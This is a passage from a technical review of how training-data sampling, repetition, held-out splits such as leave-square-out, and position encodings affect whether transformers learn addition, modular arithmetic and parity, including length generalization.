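Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, found an even larger effect of sampling. They trained transformers to add *N* numbers modulo *q*. If *N* is 16 and *q* is 257, about 94% of uniform examples contain no zeros, so the network almost never sees a sum with only two or three nonzero numbers. For each training example, they instead first drew how many numbers would be nonzero, set the rest to zero, and shuffled them. With the same network, accuracy on uniform test examples rose from 1.2% to 99.8%. During training, the network became accurate first on sums with few nonzero numbers.

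This accuracy measure is lenient because an answer counts as correct if it falls within 0.5% of *q*. For *q* = 257, that allows an error of one position on either side, and random guessing would score about 1.2%. For the largest clock, with 974,269 positions, an answer can be off by more than 4,800 positions and still count as correct. The models clearly learned something close to the sum, but these scores can't establish that they learned the exact rule.

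Too many easy examples also lower accuracy. When the program drew the number of zeros uniformly, accuracy on sums of 128 numbers was 92.7%, compared with 96.1% for a distribution that favoured fewer zeros. The gap was much wider for parity, where the program varied the string length instead. On 128-bit strings, a uniform mix of lengths gave 50.2%, which is chance level, and a non-uniform mix gave 99.7%. Training only on full-length strings also gave 50%. Altabaa and colleagues could not get transformers to fit parity at all, but these results suggest that the mix of lengths can decide whether a transformer learns it.

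### Repeating the same example

Most of these changes alter which problems are common, but an experimenter can also keep the mix of problems the same and show some individual examples more often than others. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) did this with the GCD task and two others. After one billion training examples, models that saw 25 million distinct pairs about 42 times each got 62 of the 100 GCDs right on average, compared with 27 for models that saw a new pair almost every time.

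Multiplication modulo 67, with operands up to a million, was more sensitive to repetition. After 600 million examples, models trained without repeated examples always answered 0 and scored 3%. With 50 million distinct examples, each shown 12 times, average accuracy was 59.5%, and 7 of 25 models learned the task almost perfectly. With 100 million distinct examples, average accuracy was only 5.4%. With 10 million or fewer, the models overfitted, and test loss rose while training loss kept falling.

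In the most controlled version, Charton and Kempe picked 50,000 random pairs out of 100 million and drew a quarter of all training examples from them. These pairs occurred about 3,000 times each and the others 4.5 times. The models got 69 GCDs right, compared with 27 when all 100 million pairs were equally frequent. Because the repeated pairs were a random sample, they were no easier than the rest and had the same spread of answers, so only the frequency of individual examples had changed. Choosing the repeated pairs deliberately, for instance by favouring small numbers, improved the results little or no further.

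Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation based on a simplified network that they can analyse mathematically. The input is a sequence of *T* random vectors with *d* entries each, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn which position matters and what to compute from it. Learning either makes the other easier, so progress is slow at first and then sudden, after a plateau whose length is roughly proportional to *T*√*d*. If the last vector is the same in a fraction *p* of the examples, the network learns the right output for that vector early, which strengthens its attention to the last position and makes the other vectors easier to learn. This shortens the plateau by a factor of √(*p*²*d* + (1−*p*)²), which is about 4 for *d* = 64 and *p* = 0.5. In ordinary two-layer transformers the formula fitted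 poorly, but repetition still shortened the plateau. The advantage is temporary, because repetition slows learning later and can cause overfitting in realistic networks.

For an experiment on memorization, it helps to know how many repetitions a network needs to store an example when there is no rule to find. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) measures this by training transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string of rank *k* occurs with probability proportional to 1/*k*. Because the strings are random, knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. The larger models train for 200,000 steps with 256 strings per step, so the most common string occurs about 4 million times and the rarest about 42 times. The experimenters record the step at which the model has memorized each string and how often that string had occurred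 by then.

### Counting coverage before training

The experimenter can check the effects of all these choices by running the data generator before training anything.

1. List the sub-steps of the rule separately for each position. Ten-digit addition has 100 in the units column, which never receives a carry, and 200 in each of the other nine columns, for a total of 1,900.
2. Have an ordinary program solve every generated example by the rule and record each sub-step it uses. It should also record features that involve several sub-steps, such as the longest chain of carries.
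3. Count the distinct examples that contain each sub-step, and separately count how often the network will see it, including repetitions.
4. Run the same program on the held-out problems, look up the training count of everything they need, and later report accuracy by that count.

In 10,000 uniformly sampled ten-digit sums, each sub-step in the units column occurs about 100 times and every other sub-step about 50 times, so counting single sub-steps would not reveal a gap. But the expected number of carries that pass through five or more further columns is only 0.2. Recording the length of the longest carry chain would show whether such carries are missing.

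*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides three-digit sums below 1,000 into five groups by carry pattern: no carry, a carry from the units only, a carry from the tens only, two independent carries, and a carry from the units that causes one from the tens. The last pattern makes up only about 4% of uniformly sampled examples. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) uses two simpler measures, the number of carries and the longest run of consecutive carries. Nearly all of its models' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries and a run of at least two. The run measure counts 99+99 as two consecutive carries, although neither depends on the other.

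Coverage counts can mislead if the training and test sets overlap. If an experimenter draws 5,000 two-digit sums at random, with repeats allowed, about 39% of random test sums will already be in the training set. Large ranges mostly avoid this. There are 10¹² possible pairs of numbers up to a million, so after 600 million uniform training pairs, only about 6 in 10,000 uniform test pairs would be duplicates. Log-uniform sampling makes overlap common again, since it draws the pair (1, 1) about once in every 1,200 examples. Charton tested on uniform pairs. An experimenter who wants a log-uniform test set has to remove the duplicates. The check should compare numbers rather than strings, because 7+49 and 007+049 are the same problem.

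Removing exact duplicates still leaves test sums that appear in training with their operands swapped. If the training set contains a random 80% of the 10,000 two-digit sums, then about 80% of the withheld sums *a*+*b* have their counterpart *b*+*a* in training. A lookup table that ignores the order of the operands would answer all of these correctly. The experimenter should therefore put *a*+*b* and *b*+*a* on the same side of the split. This matters most for small tables. With 10,000 training examples out of a million three-digit sums, only about 1% of test sums would have a swapped counterpart in training.

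The check should also cover the tokens, since symbols missing from training can cause failures like the one Lazić and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the thousand possible operands from the training data, and models with reversed answers remained almost perfect on the missing numbers, since all their digits still occurred elsewhere. When they instead removed the digit 5 from the units position, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, even though 5 remained common in the tens and hundreds. The experimenter therefore has to count tokens by position, because a count over the whole dataset would have missed the gap.

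## Holding out a block of the addition table

A random split rarely exposes case-based reasoning, even when the training set is smaller than the 80% considered earlier. If 70% of the two-digit sums go into training, a withheld sum away from the edge of the table has only a 0.81% chance of having none of its four adjacent sums in the training set. The chance that the training set contains no sum within two steps, where a step changes one operand by 1, is about 5 in 10 million.

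Hu and colleagues instead withheld a square of the table, which they call leave-square-out. Their standard square contains every sum in which both operands are from 40 to 60. That is 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 sums, so more than 95% of the table remains for training. But only the 80 sums on the edge of the square are next to a training sum, and 50+50, at the centre, is 11 steps from the nearest one.

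A held-out square centred on 50+50 also contains both a+b and b+a for every pair in it, so none of its sums appear in training with the operands swapped, as happens with random splits. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures this overlap for addition modulo 61. With a random third of the pairs in training, between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their swapped version in the training set.

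### The hole in the square

In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained model with 124 million parameters, instead of training from scratch. They trained it on one task at a time for 100 epochs. The five tasks were addition of numbers up to 99, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, the linear function *a* + 2*b* + 3, and a word problem that asks how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs. When trained on a random 70% of each table, the model answered all the held-out problems correctly. When the square was withheld instead, the model still solved the problems near its edge but mostly failed further in, which left a hole on a map of accuracy over the table.

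Holes also appeared when the researchers withheld squares at random positions, with sides from 20 to 40, and when they enlarged the square in proportion to larger tables, with operands up to 199 and 499. Withholding the square makes the numbers from 40 to 60 rarer in training, but the hole remained when the researchers repeated some examples to make all numbers and digits about equally common.

GPT-2 got every withheld sum right when the square had a side of 10, with operands from 45 to 55, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium, which has nearly three times as many parameters, generally did better on the larger squares but worse on the smallest.

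When GPT-2 used a scratchpad, writing out the digit and carry for each column before the answer, its accuracy depended much less on the size of the held-out square. It did better on squares with sides of 20 or more and worse on the smallest. For the standard square, the errors now filled two triangles. The model failed on 47+48 but solved 42+43. Hu and colleagues explain that 47+48 needs the step 4+4+1=9, which never occurs in training, while 42+43 needs 4+4=8, which is common there. They conclude that transformers rely on similar training cases with or without a scratchpad, and then fine-tune models to recite explicit rules.

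The networks trained from scratch also all had holes in their accuracy inside the held-out square. GPT-2 with random initial weights scored above 98% on a random test set in base 9 but still failed inside the square. A network with the Llama-2-7B architecture scored 92% on a random split in base 9 but 30.2% on the square.

### What else the square removes

Hu and colleagues made sure that every token in the test square also occurred in training, but they did not do the same check for the sub-steps. The counts of missing steps below come from working through the paper's splits by column addition and do not appear in the paper.

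The standard square withholds every sum whose operands are both from 40 to 60, so no training sum has a 4 or 5 as the tens digit of both operands. The tens column has 200 possible sub-steps, counting those with and without a carry separately, and the eight that combine these digits never occur in training. Of the 441 withheld sums, 400 need one of these eight, and the other 41 have 60 as an operand. A network that had learned column addition as a separate list of facts for each column would therefore fail on those 400 sums even if it did not rely on neighbours.

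Shintani's program, which solved a random split by reassembling sub-steps, scores 0% on a split that withholds combinations of tens digits and carry. It scores 70.1% when it can also swap the two digits in a step. Swapping would not help with the standard held-out square, because the swapped version of each missing step is missing too.

The hole alone therefore can't establish that a network reasons from neighbouring sums. The scratchpad result even fits Hu and colleagues' definition of rule-following, because the unit rules it needs are few and easy to cover. According to their own analysis, the model succeeded when it had seen every step and failed otherwise. The choice of square left the step 4+4+1 out of the training set. Hu and colleagues answer that a model that really grasped addition would generalize to the missing step. The training data do support that generalization, since hundreds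 of other examples show that an incoming carry raises the digit by one.

The scratchpad explanation also has a gap. The step 4+4=8 never occurs in the tens column in training either, so a model that solves 42+43 must have learned it from the units column of sums like 14+24. Sharing steps between columns should also help with 52+53, since 5+5=10 is just as common in the units column. But one of the triangles runs along the line where the tens column begins to produce a carry, and if the errors fill the whole area beyond that line, they include 52+53. Hu and colleagues say that the model fails there because 5+5 never occurs in the tens column in training, but neither does 4+4.

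The smaller square does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because both predict success on it and failure on the standard square. With operands from 45 to 55 withheld, 20 sums with 4+4+1 in the tens column remain in training, such as 43+48, and every other sub-step of that column also occurs at least 20 times. The centre of the smaller square is 6 steps from the nearest training sum, compared with 11 in the standard one.

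### Runs in which the explanations disagree

Hu and colleagues did two other runs in which a model that relies on neighbours should behave differently from one that lacks a sub-step. One result supports each explanation.

The table with operands up to 199 had a square of side 40 withheld from training, covering 41 consecutive numbers for each operand. The numbers 45 and 145 have the same tens digit, and 41 consecutive numbers cannot include both. So wherever the square lies, every sub-step of every column remains in training. A network that had learned the column steps could solve all the withheld sums, but GPT-2 still made errors inside the square.

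The other run trained a network with the Llama-2-7B design from scratch on base-9 sums of numbers below 700, withholding a square of side 140 centered on 350 (all three figures are in decimal). The square contains every number written in base 9 as 400 to 488, so no training sum has two three-digit operands that both start with 4. The network usually failed on exactly these sums. It correctly answered 400+388=788, but it gave 500 for 400+400, 501 for 400+401 and 502 for 400+402, instead of 800, 801 and 802. In each of these errors only the first digit is wrong, and that digit requires adding 4+4 in a position where the network never saw it in training.

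Hu and colleagues read these errors as a sign that the network confuses 400 with 388, the number just before it in base 9. But the missing step explains why the network solves only one of 400+388 and 400+400. Distance alone does not, because the two sums are next to each other in the table and almost equally far from any training sum. The network also failed to reuse 4+4=8 from the lower columns, where that sum is common, so it seems to have learned a separate set of facts for each column.

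Missing steps do not explain all the failures in base 9, however. In the smaller table, with operands up to 99, the standard square removes only the combination of 5 and 5 in the second column, which 81 of the 441 withheld sums need. The Llama-sized network got about 308 of the 441 wrong. It had also overfitted, reaching only 92% on a random split, but that would explain a few dozen of the errors at most.

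One possible reason the results differ is that the models split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for each two-digit number, whereas Llama 2's splits every number into digits. A scratchpad that treats each column separately makes GPT-2 work with single digits too. In the runs with scratchpads and in the large base-9 run, the errors largely followed the digits, while the holes for GPT-2 without scratchpads did not. But the runs also differ in model size, notation and pretraining, and the overfitted base-9 network does not fit this pattern. Testing this explanation would require training the same network twice, once with a token for each number and once with a token for each digit.

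A network can also sometimes carry out a step that was missing from its training data. Zeng and colleagues gave each digit its own token and withheld one digit at a time from the operands, so that no training problem required adding or subtracting it. The digit could still occur at the end of a two-digit answer. Their model, which they had pretrained on text without arithmetic, handled withheld digits in the middle of the range best and did worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, it did worst on 0 and 7. They suggest that the network interpolates from neighbouring digits, and 0 and 9 have fewer neighbours than 4 and 5. As a first check, they counted how many other digits had similar vectors in the trained network, and the count was highest for the middle digits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a network can add in columns and still estimate an unfamiliar step from similar ones.

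### When pretraining fills the hole

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition. Accuracy dropped along diagonal bands in both the training and test regions, with no clear hole. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1+8=10 became B+I=BA, the hole returned. Only the symbols had changed, so what the model had learned in pretraining was tied to the usual digits.

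GPT-3.5 was only slightly less accurate on the withheld block. Hu and colleagues withheld a larger square, covering 18.5% of the base-9 addition table with operands below 700, and the fine-tuned model got 97.5% of the withheld sums right, compared with almost 100% on a random split. About 65% of the sums in this square combine leading digits that never occur together in training. Even if all the errors fell on those sums, the model solved about 96% of them. Hu and colleagues still count the gap as case-based reasoning.

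They also do not take the absence of a hole in Llama's accuracy as evidence that it learned a rule. Llama might depend on cases other than the neighbouring ones, or it might have seen base-9 sums in pretraining. Both are possible, but allowing for them means that this test can support the claim of case-based reasoning but can hardly refute it. Their separate finding that the model's accuracy fell on longer numbers is better evidence that it had not learned the general rule.

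### Networks that never see digits

The run closest to a fully controlled experiment used addition modulo 59. Hu and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers from scratch with settings from an earlier study, in which such networks had solved the task by representing numbers as angles and adding them. When trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs, the networks reached 100% accuracy. They were then trained with a 17 × 17 square withheld from the middle of the table, which removed 289 pairs, or 8%. Test accuracy again rose after the networks had fitted the training set, but it remained well below training accuracy, and holes, or patches of wrong answers, appeared in the withheld square.

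In these experiments, each number usually has its own learned vector, as *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes for addition modulo 97. The network receives two arbitrary symbols rather than digits, so it cannot be missing a step of column addition.

It also becomes less clear which cases are neighbours. At the start of training, the network has no information that 21 is next to 22. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 59 turns one correct addition table into another, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). For a network with random initial weights, withholding the operands 21 to 37 is therefore the same experiment, with the numbers relabelled, as withholding the even numbers from 42 to 58 and the odd numbers from 1 to 15. If closeness matters to such a network, the network has learned it from the sums.

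The training data nevertheless contain enough information to fill in the square. For the ordinary table, 50+50 follows from the training sums 50+10=60, 10+50=60 and 10+10=20, since 60+60−20=100. The same calculation works for any withheld pair, and also for modular addition and for *a* + 2*b* + 3. It assumes only that each operand contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other, so leave-square-out is a fair test of whether a network has learned this. The five networks evidently had not fully learned it, although each of the 17 withheld operands occurred in 42 training pairs on each side of the plus sign.

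Hu's networks did not fail inside the square for lack of training pairs. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained transformers on different fractions of the 59² pairs and found that they began to solve unseen pairs once training included about a quarter of all pairs. With a random quarter, none of an unseen pair's four adjacent pairs is in the training set about 32% of the time, so a network that solves nearly all unseen pairs can't depend on having seen an adjacent one. Hu's networks trained on more than three times as many pairs as that. The comparison is not exact, because the networks in *Assign and Add* also trained on sums in which a variable such as *c* stood for a number.

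### A transformer with periodic functions

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, ran the test on a modified transformer. Attention layers let each position in a transformer draw on earlier ones. FANformer turns some of the input to these layers into sines and cosines, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. The researchers pretrained a FANformer with 1.1 billion parameters. To compare it with OLMo-1B, a standard transformer of about the same size, they fine-tuned both for 500 epochs on addition modulo 113 and on *a* + 2*b* + 3, withholding a square block of the table.

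Both models fitted the training problems almost perfectly. OLMo's accuracy in the middle of the square fell to nearly zero, while FANformer's showed no obvious drop there on either task. Dong and colleagues conclude that their design, FANformer, has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules.

The result does show that another network can fill the square from the same fine-tuning data, but the conclusion about rules is less secure. Modular addition repeats every 113 numbers, so the sines and cosines may have given the network part of the answer in advance. This explanation is less obvious for the linear function, which doesn't repeat. The models' pretraining also differed, with OLMo-1B trained on 2 trillion tokens and FANformer on 1 trillion sampled from OLMo's training data. Training both designs from scratch on the same sums would remove that difference, and including plain addition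 would show whether FANformer's advantage extends to carries.

### Splits that tell the explanations apart

To find out why a network fails on withheld sums, an experimenter needs some splits that remove neighbouring sums but keep all the sub-steps, and others that remove sub-steps but keep the neighbours. The table compares five splits. Its entries for the column steps apply to a network that stores separate facts for each column of digits.

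| What the split withholds | Farthest withheld sum from training | Missing steps | Prediction from neighbours | Prediction from column steps | GPT-2 without scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of sums | Almost always 1 step | None | Right | Right | 100% |
| Operands 45 to 55 | 6 steps | None | Right if 6 steps is close enough | Right | 100% |
| Operands 40 to 60 | 11 steps | Tens digits 4 and 5 | Wrong in the middle | Wrong on 400 of 441 | Hole |
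| 41 × 41 block, operands up to 199 | 21 steps | None | Wrong in the middle | Right | Hole |
| All sums with 4+4+1 in the tens column | 3 steps | 4+4+1 | Right | Wrong | Not tested |

The last split withholds only 45 sums, from 41+49 to 49+49. All lie within 3 steps of a training sum, closer than the middle of the small square that GPT-2 solved. The units column never receives a carry, so even a network that shares facts between columns is never trained on 4+4+1. Because 45 sums are few and a single step could be unusually easy or hard, an experimenter can repeat the test with other digit pairs. A network that passes both this split and the 41 × 41 block has either learned the rule or found a shortcut not on the list. Gray's XOR test, in which similar patterns give the wrong answer, is another way to rule out reliance on neighbours.

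A finer series of squares would also help. Withholding operands 42 to 58 leaves two training sums with 4+4+1 in the tens column, 41+49 and 49+41. Withholding 41 to 59 leaves none. A network that needs to have seen this step should do much worse once it disappears, while one that relies on neighbouring sums should decline gradually as the square grows. The drop may be less sharp in practice, because two examples out of nearly 10,000 are probably too few for a transformer to learn the step reliably.

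For networks with one token per number, the experimenter can use scattered operands instead of contiguous ones. In the modular task, the experimenter chooses 17 of the 59 numbers at random and withholds all 289 pairs made from them. This withholds as many pairs as the square did, but on average only about 1% of them lack an adjacent training pair. If the networks fail as badly as they did on the square, the cause is that training never combined these operands with each other, not that the withheld pairs were far from the training pairs.

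## Testing on longer numbers and longer strings

Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. When a block of the addition table is withheld, a network could still infer the missing sums from the training sums on every side of it. A network trained on sums of up to 40 digits has no such neighbours for a 60-digit sum, but adding column by column requires no new facts.

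Longer strings also place digits at positions the network has never used and move the digits that should be added together further apart. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the network chose the wrong digits but added them correctly.

### How a network finds the matching digits

Attention compares tokens mainly by their content, so designers usually add a position encoding to indicate where each token is. An absolute encoding has a separate vector for each position. If these vectors are learned and training strings never exceed 50 tokens, the vector for position 60 is never trained, so the network receives random values there. A relative encoding raises or lowers the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. Models without a position encoding can still get some information about order, because each position can draw only on earlier ones.

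Starting each training string at a random position gives every position vector some training, but the distances between matching digits still change with the length of the numbers. In zero-padded strings like 49+07=056, each answer digit comes 4 characters after the matching digit of the second number and 7 after that of the first. With three digits these distances are 5 and 9, and with *n* digits they are *n* + 2 and 2*n* + 3. A network that learned to look 4 and 7 characters back would get every two-digit sum right but pick the wrong digits in every longer one.

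Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that when models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added a digit next to the one they should have added.

### From two digits to three

Shintani tried to separate the causes of failure by changing one thing at a time. Training on every two-digit sum covered all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. The mildest test used the same sums with a leading zero added to each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. A one-layer network with learned absolute positions got 92.0% of the sums right in the two-digit layout and 0.08% in the three-digit layout. The arithmetic was identical, so this failure doesn't show whether the network had learned to add.

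None of four alternative position schemes exceeded 0.06% accuracy on the new layout. Models using these schemes had also learned the two-digit sums less well, with accuracies between 9% and 80%, so this is weak evidence against the schemes. The score rose to 44.3% only when Shintani added the 10,000 sums in three-digit layout to the training data. These included the test sums, so this figure measures how well a very small network fitted its training data.

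The next failure was in the hundreds digit. Two-digit sums never exceed 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer equals the carry from the tens. A network that writes the carry in the hundreds place fits all the training data but gives 0 instead of 5 in 241+320=0561. Shintani's networks seem to have done this, since they scored the carry above the true digit at the hundreds position and solved almost no real three-digit sums. After training on extra examples aimed at this confusion, they scored the true digit above the carry, while adding the same amount of duplicated data did not have this effect. Accuracy on whole answers still reached only 2.5% to 4.5%.

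The networks now often got the top two digits right and the rest wrong. For sums without a carry into the hundreds, they got the top two digits right 68.9% of the time, but only 4.8% of those answers also had both lower digits right. Training examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most, raising accuracy on whole answers to between 72% and 75% in a larger two-layer network. When the top digits were right, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which was too low when the tens produced no carry and too high when they did. A final set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%, averaged over ten random seeds.

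These stages show that a single score can reflect many different failures, but the later stages no longer test length generalization from two digits. The repairs must have included examples with real hundreds digits, since the confusion does not arise without them. Shintani also trained on only one length at first, which gives a network no evidence of how the layout changes as numbers grow. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports that networks trained to count from one number to another did not generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length. When trained on varied lengths of up to 60, they were nearly perfect up to length 150.

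### Forty digits to a hundred, and thirty to two hundred

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sums of 1 to 40 digits. Their best network solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. It wrote the units digit first, and it also had three aids for finding the right digits:

- Each digit had a letter in front of it, so that 42+39=81 would become a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The network could find the matching digits by looking for the same letter.
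- A small learned function turned the distance between two tokens into a change in attention. This encoding is called FIRE.
- The position numbers in training came from a range larger than the tests needed, so long strings did not introduce new ones.

Without the letters, none of the position schemes generalized to longer sums, and some networks did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range. The range of training lengths also mattered. Networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer ones, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits stayed accurate up to about 25, 45 and 100 digits, respectively.

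The 98% comes from the best of ten runs. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely, although they differed only in their initial weights. Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data, and the order alone also changed the result a lot. An experimenter who trained only one network could have concluded either that transformers learn addition or that they don't, and the training loss would have been nearly zero in both cases. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and amount of data, may predict the loss well but fail to predict length generalization.

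Zhou and colleagues also found about as many errors in sums with carries as in sums without, and concluded that carrying is not the main obstacle. Their test can't settle this for long chains of carries, because they are rare in random sums. Among 1,000 random 100-digit sums, only about 44 carries would pass through three or more further columns, and most samples of that size would contain none that passes through five. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains. With letters in front of the digits, most networks that wrote the units first solved all of these sums once the training lengths exceeded 40. Networks that wrote the leading digit first solved none, unless their training data also included many long chains.

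*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave digits of the same place value the same position number in the position encoding. The sum 653+49=702 was written as 653+049=2070, padded with zeros and with the answer reversed. If the numbering starts at 6, the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 get position 6, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 get position 7, and the units digits 3, 9 and 2 get position 8. The starting number was chosen at random during training so that every position vector would get some training.

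Across eight runs, one-layer networks with this encoding, trained on sums of up to 10 digits, had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 70 digits. Training on up to 30 digits extended this to 200 digits, the longest sums tested. However, Cho and colleagues chose the version of each network that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the long sums influenced which versions they reported. Networks with ordinary absolute positions did not generalize well, even when random starting points gave every position vector some training.

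The encoding also supplies part of the rule by lining up the digits, a step that a child has to learn in column addition. The networks still had to learn the column facts and the carry, and to reuse them in columns that no training sum had reached. The result shows that they could do this when the digits were already lined up.

### Addition in clock arithmetic, and learning from the top down

Whether a network can extend a task to longer numbers also depends on how the task relates to the decimal system. Shifting both numbers in a sum one column to the left shifts the answer too, so 12+34=46 becomes 120+340=460. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that relative position encodings suit addition because of this symmetry. The paper uses the same idea to explain why transformers generalize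 erratically on modular addition, with different results for a modulus of 100 than for 101, for example.

Moduli 100 and 101 differ so much because the remainder modulo 100 depends only on a number's last two digits, while the remainder modulo 101 depends on all of them. Modulo 100, a network can ignore the other digits however long the number is. Because 100 is one less than 101, the remainder modulo 101 comes from alternately adding and subtracting pairs of digits, starting from the right, so 1234 becomes 34 − 12 = 22. An experimenter who tested only modulus 100 would see excellent results on long numbers from a network that had learned to read only the last two digits.

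Networks also don't necessarily learn addition in the order that would help with longer numbers. In *Shattered Compositionality*, small transformers trained to add four numbers below 1,000 learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when they had to write the units digit first. The errors in their sums were roughly normally distributed and shrank during training, much as if the networks were refining an estimate.

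The study's explanation is that one operand's units digit, taken alone, gives no information about the answer's units digit, because the other three operands are random. But a large operand makes a large total more likely, so an operand's leading digits give some information about the answer's leading digits from the start. Once the network can predict the carry out of a column, the digits in that column become informative too. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the network failed to learn the lower digits, and error rates for most of them were still around 90% after 400,000 steps.

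The column procedure handles longer numbers by repeating the same step, starting from the units. A network that builds up its answer from the leading digit has no obvious step to repeat, which may help explain why longer sums are hard without special encodings. This link is an inference, since the main addition experiments used only operands below 1,000. The order also differs between tasks, as networks that multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the answer from both ends at once.

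### Languages that machines with a fixed memory can recognize

Formal languages allow similar tests without the need to align digits. A language is regular if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognize its strings by reading them once from left to right. For example, the strings with an odd number of 1s form a regular language because the automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1.

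Majority is not regular because the machine would have to remember how many more ones than zeros it had read, and this number can grow without limit. The Dyck language isn't regular either. With one type of bracket, a machine can recognize it by counting the open brackets. With two types, it must also remember their order, so it needs a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove only the top item. These classes are part of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory needed to recognize them.

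In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 15 tasks from this hierarchy, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, scored 100%. The best transformer across ten random seeds and five position encodings scored 52.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The transformers passed the study's threshold of 90% on only two of the 15 tasks. One of these, Even Pairs, requires only checking whether the first and last symbols match.

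Delétang and colleagues suspect that position encodings cause the failures on longer strings. On a string-reversal task, the transformer's first-layer activity was similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. Position encodings can't fully explain the failure on parity, though, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect the answer. One of the five encoding options was also to use none, which left no unfamiliar positions. The researchers caution that some weights may solve these tasks even though their training did not find them.

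### A shortcut that works only at the trained lengths

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't update a state once per symbol within a single prediction, as an automaton would. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a shallow network instead computes the final state in parallel. Randomly shifting positions during training, which covered every position in the tests, improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect.

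A network can compute parity by counting the ones and looking up whether the total is odd. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, a table with 41 entries, for totals from 0 to 40, is enough to get every string of those lengths right. But a 60-bit string with 43 ones needs an entry that the network never learned.

A table listing whether each total up to 40 is odd or even would give the right answer for almost all random 45-bit strings, because they practically never contain more than 40 ones. The networks in these experiments did worse. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, accuracy on parity did not exceed chance on strings 5 or more symbols longer than the training strings. A likely reason is that attention computes averages. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that the first layer of a transformer that mostly ignores positions essentially averages its inputs.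 For parity, this gives the network the fraction of ones instead of the total. A string with 21 ones has a fraction of 0.525 at length 40 and 0.467 at length 45, so the network would need a separate table for each length.

This also explains why majority is so much easier. Ones are in the majority when their fraction is above one half, however long the string is. The contrast Altabaa and colleagues found between the two tasks is consistent with this explanation.

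A scratchpad lets the network avoid the shortcut. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, had the network write the running parity after each bit, so that 0101 is followed by 0110. Each new symbol depends only on one input bit and the previous symbol. Without the scratchpad, all three position schemes they tested fell to 50% accuracy on strings slightly longer than those in training. With the scratchpad, two of the schemes reached strong accuracy up to 35 bits. When each input bit also had the same position number as its running parity, the networks were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

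The 2025 study used the same combination of scratchpad and shared positions for longer sums. After training on 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, the networks added as many as 30 numbers of up to 30 digits with a median accuracy of at least 90%. Networks that used the same scratchpad with FIRE or with no position encoding failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. The scratchpad reduces each prediction to a small step, and the shared positions show the network where to find the inputs for that step.

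### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes a way to predict these results from the task alone. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language designed to resemble what a transformer can calculate. A program has no loops, each line corresponds to at most one layer, and it can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic with them. The RASP-L conjecture states that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

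- A single set of weights can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs.

The conjecture fitted all seven main tasks in the study. Counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string of distinct symbols all have short programs, and networks trained on them generalized to longer inputs. Addition, parity, and copying a string with repeated symbols have no known short programs, and networks failed on longer inputs. When copying distinct symbols, the network can search the input for the symbol it last wrote and write the one that follows it. This no longer works when the string contains only a's and b's, so the network has to keep track of its exact position.

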